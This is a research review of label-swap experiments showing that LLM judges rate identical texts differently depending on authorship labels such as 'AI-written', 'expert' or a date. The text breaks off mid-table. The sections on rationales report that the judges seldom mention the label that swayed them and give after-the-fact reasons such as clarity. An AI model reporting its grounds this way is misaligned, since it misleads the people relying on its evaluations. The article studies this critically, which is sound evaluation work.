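# Authorship and source labels as unstated influences on language model evaluations

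## What is a label swap, and what can it show about a model that grades text?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text in reply to a prompt, which is the text a user sends it. Researchers, companies and journals use these models to grade text by sending a model the text with instructions and taking its answer as a rating. A model used this way is called a judge, and the practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge". The prompt often includes more than the text to be rated, such as a file name, a byline, a university, or the name of the AI system that produced an answer. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers ran experiments to find out whether such details change the rating when the text stays the same.

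### What goes into a judge and what comes out

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines a single judgement as a mapping from five inputs to one output. The inputs are a question, two candidate responses, a template with the instructions, and the settings, which include the model, the order of the responses and the temperature (a number that controls how random the model's word choices are). In a pairwise choice, the output is A, B or a tie. For an absolute score, the model grades each response separately and outputs a number, which ranges from 1 to 10 in Yagubyan's experiments.

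The prompts can be very short. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asks the model to rate the quality of a document's writing from 0 to 10, to one decimal place, and to return only the number. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, use a fuller prompt. They cast the model as an expert evaluator, give it a question and two responses, and ask which response is better in correctness and clarity. The model must also give a brief reason for its choice, called the judge's rationale.

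Much of this grading happens in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) studies three of them. In MT-Bench, a judge scores answers from 1 to 10 on 80 two-part conversations. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, it compares each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. Developers can also train a new model on a judge's preferences instead of a person's, and the new model may then pick up any slant in the judge. Outside model development, *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) lists student essays, job applications and computer code among the things that models now assess. Popov adds scientific manuscripts to the list, noting that leading economics journals adopted a commercial tool, Refine.ink, in 2026 to check papers before publication.

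Anything in the prompt can affect the output, including material outside the text under review. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2's average error in marking physics questions roughly doubled when the prompt contained a false model solution instead of none. A line about the author is a much smaller addition, and it appears to have no bearing on whether the physics is right.

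### Swapping the label

A source label is any wording in the judge's input that names who or what produced a text, whether correctly or not. A label swap is an experiment that changes only the source label on a text and compares the ratings.

Haverals and Martin use the complete design, which has three conditions. They took thirty pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), a book that retells one small incident on a bus in ninety-nine styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Judges then chose which version better fitted the style. In the blind condition, the versions were labeled only A and B. In the true-label condition, the prompt named each version's real author, and in the reversed-label condition, it swapped the two names.

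For an absolute score, the quantity of interest is the label effect:

label effect = E[score | text, label a] − E[score | text, label b]

E is the expected score, the average over all the answers the judge would give to the same prompt. With several texts, researchers compute the difference for each one and average the differences.

A label swap measures the causal effect of the label because the text stays the same. Suppose someone collected a thousand graded essays and found that those by experts scored higher. The label might have raised the scores, but experts may also write better essays. Controlling for length, vocabulary, number of errors and other measured qualities couldn't rule this out, because the judge may respond to a quality that nobody thought to measure. In a label swap, the two prompts share every property of the text, measured or not, and differ only in the label, so any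 difference between their expected scores must come from the label.

Expected scores, however, take work to estimate, because a judge's verdict on the same question can vary between runs. Yagubyan put identical comparisons to two OpenAI models fifty times each and found that, on average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority verdict for the same question. A majority vote needed eleven repeats to match the fifty-run result with 95% probability. Verdicts can vary even at temperature zero, which in principle removes chance. Ayyagari used that setting with four judges, held the model versions fixed, and still measured flip rates from 0.13% to 9.7%. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran the model Qwen3-32B three times over the conversations in MT-Bench and got the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

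One call per label therefore shows very little. How many calls are enough depends on the spread of the scores and on the size of the effect one wants to catch. Popov's pilot run gave a residual standard deviation of 0.536 points, and the aim was to detect a difference of 0.1 between two labels with 90% power at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula gives

2 × 0.536² × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 600 calls per label,

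or about 150 for each of the four documents in the study. Popov made 152. Researchers can economise by using more texts with fewer repeats of each, which estimates the average effect just as well but leaves the effect on any single text uncertain.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. An AI system has written an essay, and a judge scores it five times under each of three prompts that differ only in the label.

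| Label in the prompt | Five scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None (blind) | 6.5, 7.0, 6.5, 7.0, 6.5 | 6.7 |
| "AI-written" (true) | 6.0, 6.5, 6.0, 6.5, 6.0 | 6.2 |
| "Expert-written" (reversed) | 7.0, 7.0, 7.5, 7.0, 7.0 | 7.1 |

The label effect of "expert-written" against "AI-written" is 7.1 − 6.2 = 0.9 points. Its standard error, estimated from the spread within the two rows, is about 0.16, so chance is a poor explanation even with five calls per label. Compared with the unlabelled score in the blind row, the expert label adds 0.4 points and the AI label subtracts 0.5. Without the blind row, we couldn't tell whether the judge was raising scores for the expert label, lowering them for the AI label, or both.

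The table also shows how making only one call per condition can mislead. Someone who drew one score from the blind row and one from the "AI-written" row might get 6.5 both times and conclude that the label had no effect.

### The same swap as a pairwise choice

When a model chooses between two texts, the usual swap exchanges their labels. Marioriyad and colleagues place a sentence for each response after the two texts, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author", then run the comparison again with the attributions reversed. Some judges favour whichever response comes first, as one of Yagubyan's two models did on 21 of 29 questions. Because the responses stay in the same order, that preference is the same in both runs and can't explain a difference between them.

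Swapping the labels on two texts changes both at once, though, and that alters what the result measures. Suppose the invented essay, X, scores 6.7 unlabelled and another essay, Y, scores 7.0. Suppose also that the expert label adds 0.4 to either score, the AI label subtracts 0.5, and the judge picks whichever text it would score higher. Without labels, Y wins by 0.3. With X labelled as the expert's and Y as the AI's, X wins by 0.6 (7.1 to 6.5). With the labels exchanged, Y wins by 1.2 (7.4 to 6.2). The margin has moved by 1.8 points, twice the label effect of 0.9, because X lost 0.9 and Y gained 0.9.

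So a pairwise swap adds a gain for one label to a loss for the other, and the verdicts from the two labelled runs don't show how much each contributes. Because the two add up, the test is sensitive, especially when the texts are close in quality and a small effect can decide the winner. When the two judges in Yagubyan's experiments scored each response separately, the paired responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on average. These gaps were too small to be statistically significant, but the judges still picked winners when comparing the pairs. A shift of thirty percentage points in pairwise choices may thus correspond to a fraction of a point on a scale, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.

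Marioriyad and colleagues describe their "verdict shift rate" as the proportion of choices that change when the labels are swapped, but the figures in their results are net. They subtract the rate at which the judge picks the first response under one arrangement of labels from the rate under the other. If 20 verdicts in 100 move towards the expert label and 5 move away from it, 25 have changed but the net figure is 15. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, whether they come from chance or from a label that helps some texts and hurts others.

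### When an influence is unstated

A label's influence is unstated when the rating changes with the label but the rationale doesn't mention the label. For example, a judge might prefer essay X when it is labeled as the expert's and explain that X is clearer, then prefer essay Y when the labels are swapped and explain that Y is clearer. Each explanation looks sensible alone, so only someone who sees both runs can tell that clarity didn't determine the choice.

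The acknowledgement rate is the share of rationales that mention the source label. It has to be read together with the shift in ratings, because a rationale can mention a label that hardly affected the rating or omit one that did. When Marioriyad and colleagues labelled factual answers as written by Black or white authors, Qwen3-235B mentioned the label in 46% of its rationales, but its choices moved by a net 3 points in 100. A study like Popov's, which asks only for a number, can measure the label's influence but has no rationales to check.

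### The audit of human decisions

The method is older than language models. Economists who study hiring have long known that a gap between groups might reflect something they missed, because employers see more of an applicant than any survey records. To address this, some sent pairs of actors, one white and one from a minority, to interview for the same jobs. Critics replied that coaching could not make two people identical, and that the actors knew what the study was looking for.

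For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They randomly gave half the résumés distinctively white names (Emily Walsh, Greg Baker) and half distinctively African-American names (Lakisha Washington, Jamal Jones). Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with African-American names 6.45%. Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused the gap. Popov cites this experiment as the model for swapping file names.

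A label swap can be controlled more tightly with a language model than with human employers. An employer who received one résumé under two names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer different résumés and relied on random assignment to balance out the differences across the sample. Their result is therefore an average over many employers and résumés. Separate calls to a model share no memory, so a researcher can give the same model the same text under every label, hundreds of times, and measure the label's effect on that one text.

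In both settings, a swap shows that a label influences the rating, but not whether that influence is wrong, since a source can sometimes be fair evidence about a text. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Compared to What?* that their own tests measure how sensitive a model is to an attribute, not whether it should be.

A swap also tests only the labels tried, in the wording tried. Bertrand and Mullainathan noted that they had varied names and not race itself, and Yang and colleagues make the same point about prompts, where any edit changes both an idea and particular words. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed a model's answer 14.9% of the time, but paraphrasing a sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, so the gender swap alone was weak evidence of sensitivity to gender. One remedy is to vary the wording. Haverals and Martin repeated their experiment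 with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", in case Queneau's fame had produced the result, and found an effect of similar size. Popov chose six labels ad hoc and grants that others might give different results. How a label reaches the judge may matter too. In an exploratory check on one document, a file name crediting Claude raised Claude's score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the name appeared in the prompt, but when files were uploaded, the same label went with a fall from 4.77 to 4.49.

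## Do language models mark down text labelled as written by AI?

In three studies of models released between March 2023 and May 2025, the models mostly marked down text labelled as written by AI. The size of the effect is harder to state because it ranges from a fraction of a point on a seven-point scale to a swing of 34 percentage points in choices between two texts. The larger figure depends partly on how the researchers worded the labels.

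### The same bus story for people and models

Haverals and Martin ran the fullest of the three studies and gave people and models the same task. In Queneau's story, a young man with a long neck quarrels with another passenger on a bus and later gets advice about a button on his overcoat. Haverals and Martin made the AI versions by giving GPT-4 the plainest telling, "Notation", with a one-line instruction such as "Rewrite the story in a Cockney dialect." They cut stray introductions but otherwise left the output unchanged. The human version was always Barbara Wright's English translation.

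The labels were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Each of the 556 people compared five pairs in only one condition, so that nobody would notice the labels changing. Thirteen models did the same task between April and June 2025, comparing every pair three times in each condition. GPT-4 was not among them, so any preference for its own writing could not affect the result.

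Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time. With true labels they chose it 29.8% of the time, and with reversed labels 64.1%, a gap of 34.3 points. The labels shifted people's choices in the same direction, but less than half as much. People chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with reversed labels, a gap of 13.7 points. As in any comparison that swaps labels between two texts, these figures don't distinguish a penalty for the AI label from a preference for Queneau's name.

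The models split evenly overall, but their preferences were very one-sided in some styles. In eleven of the thirty styles, they chose GPT-4's version either less than 20% or more than 85% of the time when blind. Reversing the labels in those styles shifted their choices by at most 28 points, compared with 23 to 67 points in the other nineteen. For the Cockney pair, they chose GPT-4's version 23.1% of the time under true labels and 89.7% under reversed ones. For "Hesitation", which calls for a faltering narrator, they never chose GPT-4's version when blind and chose it about 10% of the time under either set of labels. So the labels mostly decided the outcome for pairs that were already fairly close. The 34.3-point figure depends on this mix of pairs, and would probably have been smaller with the same judges if more of the pairs had been lopsided.

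### Cohen's h

Percentage points are an awkward measure of size. A rise from 1% to 6% is much less likely to come from chance than a rise from 48% to 53%, although both are five points. The standard error of a share p estimated from n answers is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards either end. Cohen's h, the measure that Haverals and Martin use, allows for this by stretching the scale where the standard error is small. It needs a function φ whose slope at each p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), and integrating that slope gives

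φ(p) = 2 × arcsin(√p), with h = φ(p₁) − φ(p₂)

On the new scale, the standard error of a share is roughly 1/√n wherever the share lies. With angles in radians, the models' reversed-label and true-label shares give

h = φ(0.641) − φ(0.298) = 1.857 − 1.155 = 0.70

and the people's give

h = φ(0.615) − φ(0.478) = 1.803 − 1.527 = 0.28

By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

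The standard error of h is √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). With about 1,163 model answers in each condition, that gives a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.78, which matches the published one. But the formula assumes the answers are independent, and these came from thirteen models judging thirty pairs three times each. The interval is therefore too narrow for predicting what a new model would do with a new author's work.

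### How much of the effect came from the wording

The original labels differed in more than whether they named a human or an AI. One named a celebrated author and his translator, while the other named a product and used "generated" as well as "written". Queneau's name also marks an expert, and expert labels have their own effects. Haverals and Martin reran the models with two other pairs of labels and then repeated the more neutral pair at temperature zero.

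| Judges and labels | AI text chosen, blind | True labels | Reversed labels | Gap in points | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original labels | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 | 0.28 |
| Models, original labels | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 | 0.70 |
| Models, "a human" and "an award-winning AI" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 | 0.39 |
| Models, "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 | 0.47 |
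| The same neutral labels at temperature zero | 50.5% | 37.4% | 61.2% | 23.8 | 0.48 |

The new gaps are 31% to 43% smaller than the first, although Haverals and Martin describe them as comparable in size. The direction was the same, even with a prize-winning AI. With neutral wording, the effect is medium at most.

The study's best-known figure comes from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities (2025), which announced the work in *New research shows everyone prefers human writers, including AI!* and put the models' bias at 2.5 times that of people. That ratio is 0.70 divided by 0.28, so it applies only to the original labels. Dividing the models' neutral-label result by the same human figure would give about 1.7, but the human participants never saw the neutral labels, which might have reduced their bias too.

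In the same table, removing the names from the labels raised the figure from 29.8% to 39.6% when the labels were true, but barely changed it when they were false (64.1% to 62.7%). Some of the models may have recognised which text was Queneau's, in which case his name would have influenced them more on the right text than on the wrong one. Other explanations are possible, and Haverals and Martin did not test whether the models recognised the book.

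The models may have recognised Wright's translation, which appeared in 1958 and could have been in their training data. The instructions in the main experiment also opened with Queneau's name, even in the blind condition. Haverals and Martin asked the 556 human participants whether they knew the book. Of these, 69% had never heard of it and 8% had read it, and excluding those who knew it did not change the conclusion. There is no matching check for the models. Recognition couldn't create the gap by itself, because both texts were the same in every condition. However, it could help a model identify the author in the blind condition, and it could change how readily a model goes along with a false label.

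### Fourteen models as writers and judges

To rule out that GPT-4's way of writing had invited suspicion, Haverals and Martin added GPT-4 to the thirteen judges and had all fourteen models write versions of the thirty exercises, 420 texts in total. Each model then judged every text against Queneau's once per condition, at temperature zero. The judges chose the AI text 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with reversed labels. The gap between true and reversed labels was 25.8 percentage points (Cohen's h = 0.52), and it stayed between 23.6 and 27.1 points when any one model was removed as writer or judge.

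So the effect doesn't depend on GPT-4's prose, but it varies a good deal between judges. For Command R, a Cohere model, the average gap was 54.8 points. Across the 196 combinations of judge and writer, the gap ranged from −6.7 to +70 points. Each combination had only thirty comparisons per condition, so −6.7 points is a difference of two verdicts and could easily be chance. The second experiment added more AI writers but still compared them all with one human writer, Queneau.

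### Reasons that changed sides

The judges had to name their choice on the first line and then explain it. The second experiment produced 5,846 pairs of rationales in which the same model discussed the same two texts, once under true labels and once under reversed ones. Haverals and Martin sorted the arguments into six criteria. Two people tested the scheme on 98 pairs, and three models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) then coded the whole set without seeing the labels. A criterion counted as having changed sides if at least two of the three models agreed that it appeared in both rationales but favoured a different text in each.

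Arguments about vocabulary and spelling changed sides in 31.4% of eligible pairs, compared with 30.1% for arguments about keeping to a formal rule, 28.6% for fit with the genre, 25.4% for naturalness of voice, 13.1% for novelty and 9.0% for clarity. The figures for voice and novelty are the least reliable because the two human coders often disagreed about whether a rationale mentioned them at all.

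In one pair of rationales, Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated the science-fiction exercise, where Queneau's version includes the invented word "astrohelicoptering". It cited the word as a sign of a fully imagined world under true labels, but as an excess that distracted from the story under reversed labels.

Clarity's low rate understates the label's influence, because the label also affected whether judges mentioned clarity. In 43% of the pairs where clarity came up, judges mentioned it only under reversed labels, when Queneau's difficult text carried the AI label. In 15%, they mentioned it only under true labels. A judge that mentions obscurity only when the obscure text is labelled as AI-written can't contradict itself about clarity. Novelty showed the opposite pattern, with 52% of the pairs where it came up mentioning it only under true labels.

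Rule-keeping is the most informative of the six because a reader can check it. The "Lipogram" exercise bans the letter e. Wright's translation contains none, and GPT-4's version contains nine. In the first experiment, the models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs under true labels and in 23 of 36 when the label credited it to Queneau. GPT-4o mini defended it as "effectively omitting the letter 'e' throughout the narrative". People chose it less often when it was credited to Queneau, in 6 of 33 answers compared with 12 of 31 under true labels, though with so few answers that drop may be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash made a similar error about a haiku in the second experiment. Under reversed labels, it praised a poem by the model Mistral Nemo for following the pattern of five, seven and five syllables more closely, although that poem has four lines and Queneau's fits the pattern.

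The label may not have caused all of these reversals. The judges picked a different text in 32.5% of the pairs, and Haverals and Martin attribute every change to the label. But they ran each comparison only once per condition, so they could not measure how often verdicts change when the labels stay the same. The order of the two texts could also differ between runs. Their first experiment suggests that this noise is not trivial. Its consistency score gives 1 to three matching verdicts and 0.33 to a two-to-one split, and the average was 0.78. That implies splits in about a third of cases and a 22% chance that any two runs would disagree. Those runs used a temperature of 0.7, so the rate at a temperature of zero should be lower.

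The direction of the changes gives a better estimate of the label's effect. If 32.5% of verdicts changed and the net movement towards the text labelled human was 25.8 points, then about 29 verdicts in 100 moved with the label and about 3 moved against it. If chance changes go both ways equally often, they would explain about 7 of the 32.5 points, and the label would account for a change in roughly one verdict in four rather than one in three.

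The rates for the six criteria should be discounted in the same way, because they mostly repeat the changes of verdict. At least one criterion changed sides in 96% of pairs where the choice changed, and in about 1% of pairs where it stayed the same. Haverals and Martin therefore treat the rationales as after-the-fact accounts, not as a view of how the model decided. None of the six criteria covers mentions of the author, so the coding doesn't give an acknowledgement rate.

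### Italian stories with no human author

Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026), in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, avoided the problem of a famous original by using three stories that ChatGPT 4 wrote in Italian in the manner of Roald Dahl. They told four models that the author was a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. Each model filled in a questionnaire 100 times for each combination of story and label, for a total of 3,600 questionnaires. The scores were absolute, so the results show the label's effect when a judge has no other text to compare.

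| Question | Human | Human with AI | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful (1 to 7) | 5.34 | 5.25 | 4.92 |
| Exciting (1 to 7) | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.55 |
| Could win a literary prize (1 to 5) | 3.09 | 2.71 | 2.35 |
| Should be taught in schools (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 3.90 | 3.64 |
| Contains body-shaming (share of "yes") | 65.0% | 62.6% | 62.0% |
| Contains violence (share of "yes") | 33.0% | 29.0% | 30.7% |

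The AI label produced the least favourable average on all nine adjectives in the questionnaire, 0.1 to 0.7 points less favourable than the human label. Joint authorship did nearly as well as human authorship on most of them, but on prizes and schools it scored about halfway between the human and AI labels. The study had no blind condition, so the gap between those two labels could reflect a bonus for the human, a penalty for the AI, or both.

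The gap on prizes is the largest in the table, but it is weak evidence of a lower opinion of the writing, because a judge could think two stories equally good and still expect a prize jury to pass over the one by an AI. The adjectives are a better measure of that opinion. Another question, on how inclusive the story was overall, included an instruction to answer "considering the stated authorship", so its wording encouraged the difference in scores (4.08 against 3.83).

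The labels hardly changed the answers to yes-or-no questions about the stories' content. Rospocher and colleagues suggest that spotting violence or body-shaming is a more objective task than judging beauty, and that a yes-or-no answer leaves less room for a small shift. The lipogram result counts against the first explanation, since whether a text contains the letter e is as objective as any question in these studies. But the lipogram test was a pairwise choice, where small effects show up more easily, so the form of the question may matter as much as its subject.

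The study also shares a weakness with many label swaps in that it runs many repeats on few texts. Its confidence intervals describe how these four models vary from run to run on three stories, so they provide little information about other stories. For GPT-4o mini, which tended to give the highest scores, many of the differences were not statistically significant.

### Choosing which documents to cite

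A label can also influence a model that isn't grading anything. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents on a question, and a model uses them to write an answer with citations. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) labelled each document "[Human]" or "[LLM]" and checked whether the labels changed the citations.

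The researchers drew 500 questions from each of two standard collections. For each question, only one of the retrieved documents contained the answer, so a correct citation was easy to identify. They measured precision, the share of cited documents that were correct, and recall, the share of correct documents that the model cited. For some tests, they had Llama 3 rewrite documents without adding or removing information. In others, every document had the same kind of author and only the labels changed, which isolated the effect of the labels.

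When the documents were written by people, Llama 3's precision on the first collection was 57.4% if the correct document was labelled human and the rest AI, and 45.7% if the labels were swapped. GPT-4's precision was 69.1% and 65.8%. All three models cited the correct document more reliably when it was labelled human, regardless of who had written it. Across all the tests, swapping the labels changed precision and recall by 3 to 18 percentage points. When every document had the same label, Abolghasemi and colleagues found no consistent pattern, presumably because a shared label gives no reason to prefer one document over another.

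The answers changed much less than the citations. In the same comparison, Llama 3 gave the expected answer 2.4 points more often when the correct document carried the human mark, and GPT-4 gave it 1 point less often. The change in citations is still a practical problem, because readers use citations to check an answer, and anyone who publishes a document can add a line saying a human wrote it.

### Is the bias intrinsic to language models?

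Haverals and Martin argue that the agreement among their thirteen judges "strongly suggests" an intrinsic feature of transformer-based models, the transformer being the network design behind almost all current language models. The models in the three studies were these:

| Study | Models tested, with month of first release |
|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin | GPT-4 (March 2023, second experiment only); GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (September 2023); GPT-4o mini and Mistral Nemo (July 2024); Command R 08-2024 (August 2024); Qwen 2.5 72B (September 2024); Claude 3.5 Haiku (November 2024); Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024); DeepSeek V3 0324 (March 2025); Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025); Mistral Medium 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 0528 (May 2025) |
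| Rospocher and colleagues | GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024); Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024); Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) |
| Abolghasemi and colleagues | GPT-4 0314 (March 2023); Llama 3 8B (April 2024); Mistral 7B v0.3 (May 2024) |

The agreement between the models makes an accident of one company's training unlikely, but it doesn't show that their shared architecture is the cause. Their developers also trained them all on large and probably overlapping bodies of human writing, then trained them further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. A bias learned at either stage would appear in all of them just as reliably. No study here included a model with a different architecture, or compared a chat model with the version that existed before its developers trained it on human preferences.

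Haverals and Martin themselves suggest that models learn the bias in training, because mentions of AI writing in the training text often come with criticism and because training on human preferences rewards deference to people. If so, "intrinsic" is the wrong word for the bias, and different training could weaken it.

The effect also varies more between models than a fixed property of the transformer design would suggest. In the first experiment, h ranged from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the second, arguments about vocabulary changed sides in 13.5% of GPT-4's eligible pairs, 38.6% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's and 55.6% of Command R's. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct came from the same developer in the same year. Later tests have found smaller effects in newer models, which are still mostly transformers. Comparing models before and after preference training, with neutral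 labels and human texts that the models can't have seen, would test the claim much better than adding a fifteenth model as a judge.

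## Does an expert label raise the rating, and does the judge say so?

Some of the preference for texts under Queneau's name could be a preference for expertise. One research group tested this in two papers, using ordinary answers from the internet attributed to an expert, a human, an AI or an unknown source. Only GPT-4o was tested with the expert label. It chose answers more often when they carried that label, but never mentioned the label in its rationales.

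### Four labels on the same answers

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. The longer 2026 paper by Marioriyad and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-235B, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama3-70B. In both papers, the judges compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of factual questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark.

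The labels stated that a response "was written by a human author", "was written by a human expert in the field", "was generated by a large language model (LLM)" or "was generated by an unknown source". Each comparison had two runs, with a label on every first response in one run and on every second response in the other. People wrote all the ELI5 answers, so the LLM label was always false for them.

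Each result from 2025 is a net shift in percentage points, followed by the two rates it is based on: how often the judge chose the first response when it carried the first label named, and how often when it carried the second.

| Labels compared | GPT-4o, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ELI5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, unknown | 18 (62 − 44) | not tested | not tested | not tested |
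| Human, unknown | 7 (54 − 47) | 14 (78 − 64) | 3 (51 − 48) | 6 (85 − 79) |
| Human, AI | 4 (45 − 41) | 16 (78 − 62) | 6 (56 − 50) | 22 (83 − 61) |
| AI, unknown | 4 (43 − 39) | 4 (72 − 68) | 5 (52 − 47) | 5 (58 − 53) |

Marioriyad and colleagues read these figures as a ranking, with expert first, then human, AI and unknown. All thirteen shifts fit that order, but the top and bottom positions are less certain than the middle ones.

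No judge compared an answer labelled as an expert's with one labelled simply as human. The expert label beat "unknown" by more than the human label did, which is indirect evidence that judges favour the expert label over the human one. "Unknown" is also a poor stand-in for having no label, because it uses the same verb as the AI label, "generated". Part of the 18 points may therefore be a penalty for the unknown source, and the tables include no blind condition that could separate that penalty from a bonus for the expert label.

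The comparisons disagree about whether the "AI" or the "unknown" label ranks lowest. If "unknown" ranked below "AI", the human label should gain more against "unknown" than against "AI". On the LitBench stories it gained less. For GPT-4o, it gained 14 points against "unknown" and 16 against "AI", and for Gemini, 6 and 22. The direct comparison puts "AI" ahead of "unknown", but by only 4 or 5 points.

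The choice of labels also seems to have changed how strongly Gemini favoured the first position, which can be seen in the bracketed rates but not in the net figures. Averaged over both runs, Gemini chose the first LitBench story 82% of the time when the labels were "human" and "unknown", but about 56% of the time when they were "AI" and "unknown". A fixed bonus for each label can't explain this difference, because each label was on the first story in one run and on the second in the other. The paper doesn't explain it.

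The 2026 paper compares human and AI labels for all six judges. On LitBench, the net shift towards "human" was 45 points for Gemma, 25 each for Qwen and Claude, 16 for GPT-4o, 11 for Llama and 7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On ELI5, it was only 6 or 7 points for GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen and Llama. The GPT-4o results don't count as a replication because they probably come from the same runs as the 2025 results. The two sets match in every shared comparison except human against AI on ELI5, where the shift is now 6 points instead of 4.

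For the other five judges, the closest label to "expert" is one that calls the author educated or uneducated. On LitBench, the "educated" label scored higher than "uneducated" by 74 points with Qwen, 65 with Claude, 46 with Llama, 35 with Gemma, 19 with Gemini and 8 with GPT-4o. Because "uneducated" is disparaging, much of this gap may be a penalty for that label. Still, GPT-4o had the smallest gap, which suggests that testing the expert label on GPT-4o alone may have understated its effect on other judges.

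### What 100 pairs can establish

The shifts that Marioriyad and colleagues publish are net figures, so they don't show how many verdicts changed in total. The three columns below are invented, but each matches GPT-4o's published rates for the expert label (62 first choices, then 44).

| What happened to the 100 verdicts | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer chosen in both runs | 44 | 30 | 6 |
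| Second answer chosen in both runs | 38 | 24 | 0 |
| Verdict moved with the expert label | 18 | 32 | 56 |
| Verdict moved against it | 0 | 14 | 38 |
| All verdicts that changed | 18 | 46 | 94 |
| Net shift | 18 | 18 | 18 |

If the verdict shift rate counts every verdict that changed, as its definition requires, it is therefore somewhere between 18% and 94%.

The number of changes also determines how far chance could explain the result. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no data, ignores the pairs where the verdict stayed the same. If the label had no overall pull, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b verdicts moving towards the label and c against it, the test statistic is

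z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

and a result counts as significant at the usual 5% level when z exceeds 1.96. The three cases give 4.2, 2.7 and 1.9. The expert effect is thus hard to put down to chance unless a large majority of GPT-4o's verdicts changed, which would be surprising at temperature zero.

The smaller shifts are much more fragile. A net shift of 7 points is significant if seven verdicts moved with the label and none against it (z = 2.6), but not if ten moved with it and three against (z = 1.9). For a shift of 4 points, one contrary verdict is enough to lose significance. More generally, suppose that 20 verdicts in 100 change. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, it must then be about

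(1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.20 ÷ 100) = 0.125,

or 12.5 points. The expert result on ELI5 is larger than this, as are most of the human-against-AI results on LitBench. All the other source effects on ELI5 are smaller.

The gender labels give a rough check on this calculation. When Marioriyad and colleagues labelled authors as male or female, the net shifts ranged from 6 points in favour of women to 4 in favour of men, which they treat as negligible. For most judges, the human label's advantage over the AI label on ELI5 is about as large. It is more believable than a gender effect of the same size because its direction is consistent across judges, although the judges all rated the same 100 pairs, so their results are not fully independent.

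The "expert" label's effect was 11 points larger than the "human" label's (18 against 7). If 30 verdicts changed in one comparison and 21 in the other, and the two were independent, that gap would have a standard error of about 7. So GPT-4o very probably preferred an expert to an unknown source, and it may also have preferred an expert to an ordinary human. Labelling one answer as an expert's and the other as an ordinary person's would test the second preference directly.

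### What the judges wrote in their rationales

The acknowledgement rate was close to zero for every source label. In 2025, Marioriyad and colleagues counted rationales that gave the label as a reason for the verdict, and found none in any condition. In 2026, they counted any explicit reference to the label, and the highest rate for source labels was 2%, for Qwen on ELI5. On LitBench, Gemma's choices moved by 45 points, but only 1.5% of its rationales mentioned the source. Each comparison produced about 200 rationales, so a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

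The judges justified their choices by citing qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. This is consistent with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which showed that a model's step-by-step explanation can justify a biased answer without mentioning what biased it.

The prompt is probably part of the reason the judges rarely mentioned the label, because its criteria for the ELI5 answers were correctness and clarity. Authorship is neither, so a judge that followed the instructions closely would leave out the author even if the label had influenced its choice. Neither paper asked the judges directly whether the label had influenced them. The low rates of mention therefore show that the rationales were incomplete, but they are weak evidence of concealment.

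### Mentioning a label does not remove its effect

Date labels produced a different pattern. The prompt described one response as written recently, in 2025, and the other as written a long time ago, in 1950. Every judge preferred the recent one, and two often said so when the task was factual. The table gives results for five of the six judges.

| Judge | ELI5: net shift to "2025" | ELI5: rationales that mention the date | LitBench: net shift to "2025" | LitBench: rationales that mention the date |
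|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama3-70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
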